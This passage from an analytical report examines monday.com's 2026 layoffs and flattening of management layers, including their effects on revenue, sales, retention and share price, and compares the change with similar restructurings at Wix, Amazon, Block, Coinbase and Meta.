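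On that assumption, annualised revenue per employee would have risen 29%, from $460,000 in the second quarter to $592,000 in the third. Nearly all of that increase comes from having fewer employees. It would be just as large if the remaining employees worked exactly as before and customers kept paying their subscriptions.

Spending was already shifting between departments before the layoffs. In the second quarter, sales and marketing spending fell to 41% of revenue from 47% a year earlier, while research and development rose to 23% from 20%, partly because of the strong shekel. The sales and marketing share may well fall further after the cuts in George's organisation, though some of that decline would probably have happened without them.

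The only direct statement about speed came from Zinman, who said on the August call, "We feel the teams are moving faster". He gave no measurement and spoke less than three weeks after the announcement, when the company had only just held dismissal hearings in Israel. In October monday.com launched a platform for AI agents that hold spoken conversations with customers, but its developers may well have started work before July, so the launch is poor evidence that the new structure is faster.

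### Sales and customer support

According to FinancialContent's *MNDY Q3 2026 deep dive* (2026), management said the layoffs had caused disruption "particularly in sales productivity and customer support" and acknowledged lingering effects in the fourth quarter. It expected productivity to improve over time, but Zinman said a change on this scale would not happen in one quarter, and Glazer thought the company was "probably a few quarters" from greater stability.

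The executives' admission is better evidence than Zinman's remark about speed, because they had little reason to exaggerate these problems. But it concerns the layoffs as a whole, so it does not show whether losing managers did more harm than losing other staff.

Sales productivity fell even though George had said the cuts mostly spared salespeople with personal targets. Some of them may have lost the colleagues who trained them, analysed their data or looked after their existing customers, and others may have a new manager with more people to supervise. But monday.com was also directing its sales staff towards larger customers, who take longer to decide, and management said the new pricing was making purchases slower and more complicated. In August George had seen no material change in how long sales took. By November they were taking longer, and the restructuring is only one of several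 possible reasons.

More small customers were leaving, and fewer were joining. Management linked this to its decision to give small customers lower priority, which was also its reason for cutting the staff who served them. Poorer support could also have led some customers to leave, but FinancialContent gives no response times or satisfaction scores to show how far service declined.

Partners will be a useful source on this, because George wanted them to take over more of the sales to small customers. Tyler Manee of Ability Ops told Kovar in July that he expected little effect on his business, but the change had not yet had time to reach his clients.

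Large customers show no comparable problem so far. The number paying more than $50,000 a year rose by 204 during the quarter to 5,038, and more than 30% of them now pay for AI credits. Annual recurring revenue from AI products reached $36 million, about 2.4% of the company's total, which passed $1.5 billion in July. However, some dissatisfied customers may still be waiting for their contracts to end.

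Net dollar retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, probably fell by one point both for all customers and for those with more than ten users. In the second quarter, the rates were 109% and 113% respectively. FinancialContent reported a drop from 113% to 108% in a single quarter, but that comparison almost certainly mixes the two measures. Its longer analysis the next day gave 112% and described it as in line with the previous quarter. In August, Glazer had already forecast 108% for the year, mainly because the effect of earlier price rises was fading and customers were upgrading less than expected.

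### The share price since August

Investors reacted badly to both sets of results. On 10 August the shares fell by as much as 12% in early trading before recovering to about 5% down. CTech attributed the fall mainly to the unchanged revenue forecast. CTech's *Monday's AI business surges, but investors send shares down* (2026) had reported a drop of around 10% before the market opened.

The shares briefly passed $100 in August, fell back, and then rose above $100 again with a 17.9% gain in the week to 23 October. FinancialContent's *Why monday.com (MNDY) stock is down today* (2026) connected a 6.5% rise that week with investors moving money from chip makers into software companies in general. That explains the timing better than the restructuring, which Globes' *Layoffs and AI agents lift monday.com 80% since April* (2026) credited in its headline, because the layoffs were three months old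 by then. The launch of the voice agents may also have helped.

Much of the gain had disappeared before the November results. On the morning of 9 November the shares were down 4.4% at $82.14, which implies a previous close of about $86. The next day UBS lowered its price target to $90, which Wallace (2026) reported was 17.83% above the last closing price. This implies that the shares closed at about $76.40 on 9 November, down 11% on the day.

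Globes reported that investors were focusing more on the founders' warning of operating difficulties than on the profit. The shares were at $76.40, only about 5% above their last close before the July announcement.

### Why the results cannot isolate the effect of fewer layers

A subscription company's revenue reacts slowly to changes in new sales. Suppose a company has $1,500 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) and normally adds $60 million each quarter, at an even pace. If disruption reduces that new business by a fifth, ARR at the end of the quarter is $12 million lower than it would have been. Because the shortfall builds evenly, it averages $6 million over the quarter. That is an annual figure, so the quarter's revenue falls short by a fourth of it, $1.5 million, or 0.4%. monday.com's third-quarter revenue could therefore have beaten the forecast even if the restructuring had badly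 damaged new sales.

Net dollar retention takes even longer to reflect a change, because the company publishes it as a weighted average of the last four quarters. If the rate for the latest quarter fell by four points and nothing else changed, the published figure would fall by only about one point.

Profit reacts faster, but changes in it don't separate the effect of removing management layers from the effect of layoffs in general. Spending would have fallen by about as much if monday.com had cut the same amount of pay without dismissing any managers. The third-quarter margin was well above the roughly 15% the company forecast for the year in July, which is evidence of lower spending but not of faster or better decisions.

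The company made many other changes within a few months. It introduced the AI Work Platform and the new pricing in May, then gave CRM and service their own teams, moved its sales effort towards large customers and started monday Frontier, a group of engineers and consultants who help customers introduce AI. Any of these changes could speed up or slow down growth in 2027.

Exchange rates also make the restructuring's effect on margins harder to measure. They lowered the second-quarter margin by 2.1 percentage points. A change of that size in the third quarter would be worth about $8 million, nearly a third of the full quarterly saving from the layoffs. A weaker shekel could therefore raise the margin even if efficiency had not improved, and a stronger one could hide a real improvement.

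### Measures that would show it

Besides the missing layer counts and spans of control, outsiders would need measures of the work that the new structure was supposed to improve:

- how long comparable decisions take from request to answer, and how much of that time is spent waiting for approval
- how many decisions teams make without asking anyone above them
- how long comparable product changes take to reach customers, and how often the company has to correct or withdraw them
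- how quickly customer support answers and solves problems
- how many of the remaining employees resign, and how much time their managers have for them

monday.com already tracks something close to the third of these. In May Mann said that the time needed to bring a product to market had fallen by 38% since 2025, an improvement the company achieved under the old structure. A further fall after July would therefore not be enough to credit the flattening. The time would have to fall faster than it was falling before.

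The best comparison would be between teams that lost a layer of management and teams that lost staff but kept all their layers. Suppose both kinds of team took ten days to make a typical decision in June, and now the teams that lost a layer take six days and the others take eight. The two-day reduction they share probably comes from something else, such as better AI tools or fewer projects, and the extra two days are a reasonable estimate of the effect of removing the layer. The estimate would be less reliable if monday.com had chosen to flatten the teams that were easiest to speed up.

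Such a comparison would also have to run well into 2027. Glazer expects the disruption to last a few more quarters, and figures from that period would probably understate how well the new structure will work once people have settled into it.

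## How other companies flattened their hierarchies in 2026

At least five other technology companies flattened their hierarchies in 2026: Wix, Amazon, Block, Coinbase and Meta. Executives at all five spoke of removing layers or managers, and Amazon, Coinbase and Meta also set numerical rules, which monday.com has not done. Meta has since begun to bring some managers back, so it offers the most evidence of what can happen afterward.

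### Wix, the closest case

On 28 May 2026, eight weeks before monday.com's announcement, Wix's chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, told staff he was cutting roughly 20% of the workforce. CTech's *Wix confirms 20% layoffs as CEO warns of AI era reset* put the number at about 1,000 people, and a later Globes article put it at about 920. Wix and monday.com are both Israeli, and each had lost about half its market value since January. Investors feared that customers would use AI to build their own replacements for the companies' products.

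In his letter, Wix CEO Abrahami promised "fewer levels between any member of our leadership and the most junior person", but didn't give a number. He expected faster decisions, clearer ownership and less distance between those who set direction and those who build the product, according to Globes' *Wix CEO blames strong shekel for layoffs*. Wix also created jobs built around working with AI, such as Xengineer. Press accounts of the letter do not mention AI taking over any management tasks.

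He acknowledged more openly than monday.com's founders that fewer layers "also means a smaller number of people". He also blamed the strong shekel, because most of Wix's teams work in Israel while its revenue is largely in dollars. monday.com pays many of its staff in shekels too, but did not give the exchange rate as a reason for its layoffs.

Removing management layers can explain only part of Wix's 20% cut. If every manager has six direct reports, about one employee in six is a manager, so a company could dismiss all its managers and still fall short of 20%. Most of the people who left Wix were probably individual contributors, and Wix had financial reasons to cut their jobs. CTech reported that the company's move into AI had raised its spending on marketing and infrastructure. The Next Web's *Wix is cutting 20% of its workforce* adds that Base44, an AI business Wix had bought, reportedly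 reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within about a year of its founding.

### Three rationales for fewer managers

Executives at these companies gave three different reasons for needing fewer managers:

- **Coordination:** AI can collect information, track progress and keep teams aligned, so fewer people need to do it.
- **Small teams:** AI lets a few people do the work of many, which leaves less for managers to coordinate.
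- **Bureaucracy:** layers of approval slow a company down, whatever AI can do.

The three rationales depend on AI to different degrees. If AI tools proved much weaker than expected, a company that relied on the coordination rationale would have nobody to pass information between teams, and one that relied on the small-team rationale would have too few people for its work. The bureaucracy rationale would still hold, because unnecessary approvals waste time with or without AI.

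The small-team rationale is also a weaker argument for removing layers than it seems. With six direct reports per manager, even a 60% cut in staff removes only about half a level, so to remove a whole level the company still has to give managers more direct reports or let some teams work without a manager.

Abrahami justified removing layers mainly as a way to reduce bureaucracy. He gave AI as the reason Wix had to change now, and the new jobs suggest he also expected some employees to produce more with it.

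### Amazon and bureaucracy

Amazon had been flattening its corporate workforce for more than a year before 2026. In September 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, set a target of at least 15% more individual contributors per manager by the end of March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he later said the company had exceeded that target.

A company can meet such a target without dismissing anyone. Suppose a department has 100 managers and 600 individual contributors, or six per manager. A 15% increase would raise the ratio to 6.9. The department could get there by dismissing 14 managers, by moving 12 of them into individual contributor jobs, or by hiring 90 individual contributors and keeping every manager. The last option would reduce the share of managers without removing any approvals.

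In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts and said it expected to find more layers to remove in 2026. It cut about 16,000 more jobs in January 2026. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff the aim was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy" (Amazon, 2026).

The two rounds cut about 30,000 jobs from a workforce of more than 1.5 million, but most of that workforce, as DW pointed out, does not work in offices. AllMind's *What Andy Jassy's shareholder letter tells us about his vision* puts the corporate staff at about 350,000, so Amazon cut roughly 9% of its corporate jobs, with about half of the cuts in 2026. At six direct reports per manager, all of the jobs cut could in principle have been managers' jobs, but neither message gives the number of managers cut.

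Amazon gave AI a small and changing part in its explanation. In October, Galetti wrote that AI was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up, but she did not mention AI in her January message. According to Fortune, Jassy had earlier complained of middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything". His complaint was about how managers use their authority, which a company can restrict without new technology.

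Galetti also wrote in October that earlier changes had made teams faster and given many employees more ownership. Both this claim and Zinman's remark that monday.com's teams felt faster are executives' impressions, unsupported by measurements.

### Block and AI as a coordinator

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made by far the largest cut. On 26 February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000 (Fortune, 2026). He told shareholders that "a significantly smaller team" using AI could do more and do it better. Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Fortune, 2026).

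That letter used the small-team rationale. Five weeks later, Dorsey and Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia published a much fuller argument, based on coordination, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They argue that hierarchies exist mainly to pass information up and down. One leader can manage only about three to eight people, so large organisations need many layers, and each layer slows the information down.

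Their substitute is a "company world model", an AI system that keeps an up-to-date picture of the whole business. Block's staff work remotely, so most of their decisions, code, plans and problems already exist as digital records. The system would read those records and show every employee what others are building, what is delaying them and where the money is going. A second model would use payment data to predict what each customer needs.

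Dorsey and Botha divide the work that remains among three roles:

- Individual contributors build and run one part of the system, using information that a manager once gave them.
- Directly responsible individuals take on a problem that cuts across teams, such as why certain merchants are leaving, for perhaps 90 days. They have full authority to call on people from several teams.
- Player-coaches develop the people around them and also write code or design products themselves.

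Block's plan leaves "no need for a permanent middle management layer". AI would automate progress reports and also influence what the company builds. For example, the system might detect that a restaurant is about to run short of cash and put together a loan offer without any product manager deciding to create one. If a customer needed a service that Block lacked, that service would go on the list of things to build.

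The plan is weakest on disputes. Suppose two directly responsible individuals need the same three engineers next month. Each can see in the world model what the engineers are doing, but both have full authority to call on them. The essay does not explain who would decide between the two individuals. In an ordinary hierarchy, the manager above both would decide.

Aksu (2026), writing for the consultancy Digitopia, says Block aims to cut its management layers from five to two or three. The essay contains no such figure, so the claim needs better support. The goal would be very demanding because, in a full pyramid of about 6,000 people, managers would need an average of 8.5 direct reports with three management layers and nearly 18 with two.

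Dorsey and Botha concede that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the system will probably break before they work. They also acknowledge that Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew and that Valve's structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. They believe AI removes the obstacle those companies faced, but the essay has no figures on how fast or how well Block now makes decisions.

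monday.com, whose boards hold similar records, did not use the coordination rationale for its own restructuring.

### Coinbase's limits on layers and managers

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, set the most precise rules. On 5 May its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that it would lay off 14% of its staff, just under 700 people. The announcement, as published in Markets Media, limits the hierarchy to "5 layers max below CEO/COO". According to *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), each leader would also have 15 or more direct reports, and "pure managers" would give way to player-coaches, who both lead and do individual work.

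Coinbase's limit of five layers below the chief executive may require little change. The company had roughly 4,300 employees after the layoffs, and five layers can hold that many if managers average just over five direct reports, about what Gallup found for the median US manager. If Coinbase does not count individual contributors as a layer, the average can be below four.

The minimum of 15 direct reports is much harder to meet than the limit on layers. A company of 4,300 people needs about 720 managers if each has six direct reports. With 15 each, it needs about 290 and has only about three levels below the chief executive. If every Coinbase manager had at least 15 direct reports, the company would probably be well within its limit on layers.

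Managing people and doing individual work also compete for the same hours. If each direct report takes two hours a week, 15 of them take 30 hours, leaving ten in a 40-hour week for individual work. The Work Forward's *Your player-coach is drowning* argues that the player-coach is an old idea, but that companies are now giving these managers more people, more projects and AI to oversee. The newsletter attacks the trend, but Gallup's data on managers who also do individual work are consistent with its argument.

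Armstrong expected this to work mainly because he thought AI made small teams sufficient. He said engineers were finishing in days what used to take a team weeks, and staff without technical training were writing code. Coinbase planned to try "AI-native pods", some with only one person, who would direct AI agents and do the work of an engineer, a designer and a product manager. A one-person team needs no internal coordination, but someone still has to make sure its work fits with everyone else's.

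Armstrong also argued that management layers slow things down. His plan to rebuild Coinbase "as an intelligence" resembles Dorsey and Botha's language, but he gave less detail than they did about any system that would take over coordination from managers.

Falling cryptocurrency prices are a simpler explanation for the number of layoffs. Armstrong himself gave the downturn as one reason, and Dan Dolev, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, called it "probably the real reason for most of the cuts", according to Unchained. Coinbase had already cut 18% of its staff in the downturn of 2022 and another 21% in January 2023. But a downturn does not explain why a company would limit its management layers or require its managers to write code.

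SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Coinbase expected to spend $50 million to $60 million on severance and related benefits. That is more than $70,000 for each person leaving, compared with monday.com's $48,000 to $56,000.

### Meta's plan for smaller teams

Meta had flattened its organisation before, in 2023, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave. By the end of 2025 Meta's headcount was back at its 2022 level.

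In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior executives at Meta drew up Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. AI agents would do much of the daily work, supervised by small groups of employees. Katie Paul of Reuters reconstructed the plan from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes an internal presentation in which teams of three to five people did the work of 10 to 20.

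Meta's plan relied mainly on the small-team rationale and partly on the coordination one. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* reports that executives wanted fewer layers of middle management and planned to use agents' analysis to help set daily priorities. Under the plan, engineers, designers and product managers would increasingly become general-purpose "builders", which would reduce the need for someone to coordinate specialists.

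Gergely lists practical problems with such small teams. If one person in a team of four is on holiday and another is ill, two people have to do everything. He estimates that a team that has to respond to technical faults at any hour needs at least six engineers. Junior engineers also have fewer colleagues to learn from. monday.com promised smaller teams too but did not say how small, so it is unclear how far these problems apply there.

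Meta planned the widest span of control, in its new applied AI engineering unit. *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) reported in March that the unit would have 50 employees per manager, twice what is usually considered the limit. At that ratio, 1,000 engineers would need 20 managers, compared with about 140 if each manager had seven direct reports. A manager who spoke with each of 50 employees for 15 minutes a week would spend 12.5 hours a week in those conversations.

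André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour at Bayes Business School in London, predicted that the arrangement would "end in tragedy". He expected less experienced staff to go unnoticed, managers to burn out, and the loudest employees to take up most of the managers' attention. But he thought AI might help by assigning tasks and advising employees.

He also said that flat structures suit software engineering better than most work, because engineers coordinate with each other and share professional standards. That argument applies less to monday.com, where the only department an executive has said was flattened is sales and customer support.

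Meta announced company-wide changes on 18 May, when its head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told staff in a memo that the company would eliminate managerial roles and move 7,000 employees to new AI projects. She wrote that many departments could now work with "a flatter structure" and small teams, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). Two days later, Meta laid off about 10% of its staff, or roughly 8,000 people. It had also closed 6,000 open positions. Tronco (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that managers were more likely than others to lose their jobs.

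### Meta's partial reversal

Meta had planned another round of layoffs for November. Zuckerberg stopped the planning on the night of 19 May, hours before the first round. According to Arise News, Meta later said it had been considering scenarios and had never assumed it would carry out all of them. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind.

One possible reason is that the AI tools were producing less than executives had hoped. In July Zuckerberg told staff that agent development had not accelerated as expected over at least the previous four months, so he may already have seen the problem in May, when he cancelled the November cuts. Employees were also openly protesting by then, partly over software that tracked their mouse movements to train AI.

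Engadget gives some of Meta's internal figures, all compared with a year earlier:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to AI software platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or improved features that reached users | +36% |
| Technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent on those incidents | +70% |

Meta's staff were writing far more code, but the number of features reaching users grew much more slowly. If the counts of code changes and features cover the same products, each new feature took more than twice as many code changes as before. Time spent on incidents probably used up some of the gain.

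These figures are evidence against the assumption that a team can shrink in proportion to the extra code it produces with AI. They are weaker evidence about the effects of removing management layers. Gergely spoke to teams that had lost important engineers to AI training work, and others had cuts of 30% to 40%. Incidents could have increased because the people who understood the systems had left, even if every manager had stayed.

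Meta reversed course in September. Tronco, citing a Business Insider article based on four people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had begun asking individual contributors in its applied AI division whether they would like to manage people again. Some employees had been managers before they moved to the division. The change was voluntary, and neither the number of new managers nor the number of people each now manages is public.

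The most natural explanation is that 50 employees per manager proved too many, about six months after the ratio became public. But the division had also taken in thousands of employees within a few months, some of them unhappy about the move. A new and fast-growing division might need more managers for a while, even if settled teams worked well with very few. Meta also kept small teams in other parts of the company, so its retreat from flattening is limited to one extreme case.

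Spicer told Zillman that companies removed many middle managers when they computerised their offices in the 1980s and 1990s, then added even more as their business became more complicated. If he is right, the number of layers a company has shortly after a restructuring is a poor guide to how many it will have in ten years.

### Atlassian and the industry counts

Atlassian, which competes with monday.com, is a useful contrast but does not belong in the comparison, because its March letter to staff does not mention layers, spans of control or fewer managers (Atlassian, 2026). The company said it would cut about 10% of its workforce, or some 1,600 people, to pay for AI and sales to large companies, and promised to reorganise so that it could move faster. The one specific change it described to its structure, dedicated leadership teams for groups of products, could require more managers.

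Atlassian's letter addressed replacement more directly than monday.com did. Both companies denied that their approach was to replace people with AI, but Atlassian added that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend that AI did not change the number of roles it needed in some areas.

Many more companies laid off staff than announced changes to their hierarchies. The Next Web's article on Wix reported that technology companies had cut more than 95,000 jobs in roughly 250 events by late May, according to industry trackers. An event in such counts is usually one round of layoffs at one company. The total includes jobs cut for any reason, so it does not show how many of the layoffs involved AI or removed managers. monday.com's 620 job cuts came later and would have added less than 1% to the total.

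In a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*. The share of companies that did so may differ, because large companies employ more of the people who might answer. The survey also relies on what employees noticed, while Ewens and Giroud's job data up to 2023 showed existing companies adding layers more often than removing them.

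### Where monday.com fits

The table uses the rationale each company relied on most to explain why it needed fewer managers.

| Company, 2026 | Staff cut | Rule for the hierarchy | Part given to AI | Main rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January | about 5% of corporate staff, after 4% in October 2025 | fewer layers; previously, 15% more individual contributors per manager | a reason to move faster | bureaucracy |
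| Block, February | about 40% | no permanent middle management; player-coaches | sharing information and coordinating work | coordination |
| Coinbase, May | 14% | at most five layers below the top; 15 or more direct reports; no pure managers | much of the work of very small teams | small teams |
| Meta, May | about 10% | fewer managers; 50 employees per manager in one unit | much of employees' daily work | small teams |
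| Wix, May | about 20% | fewer levels, no number | new AI-based jobs | bureaucracy |
| monday.com, July | about 20% | fewer layers, no number | a new product and a reason to move faster | bureaucracy |

monday.com is most like Wix and Amazon. All three blamed layers for slow decisions and used AI mainly to explain why they had to speed up. monday.com also said that AI had made its employees more productive, which could have supported the small-team rationale, but it did not use that to justify smaller teams or fewer managers.

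The founders' promise of fewer layers, faster decisions and greater ownership was typical too. Abrahami had promised almost the same in May, Gale had written of teams that could move faster "with more ownership", and Amazon had linked layers and ownership since at least October. Wording this common is poor evidence of how monday.com worked before July, although the companies may well have had similar problems, since all had grown large. Monday.com's complaint that a few days' work often took many months is more informative because it is more specific.

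monday.com's cut was large for a company relying on the bureaucracy rationale. Amazon removed about 9% of its corporate jobs over two rounds, less than half monday.com's share. Like Wix, monday.com must have cut many jobs for reasons other than flattening, such as its shift away from small customers.

Unlike Amazon, Coinbase and Meta, monday.com did not set a numerical target, and neither did Wix. A number would have let employees and investors check whether monday.com had kept its promise. A limit like Coinbase's five layers might change little at a company of monday.com's size, so a target for the average number of direct reports per manager would be more informative.

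monday.com differs most from Block in what it said about replacement. Dorsey told shareholders that a much smaller team with AI could do more, and then described the managers' work that AI would take over. Anyone can therefore judge Block by whether its system does that work. monday.com denied replacing people with AI and did not say who now does the work of the managers who left. It also gave no sign of whether the remaining managers have to do individual work as well, as they do at Block and Coinbase.
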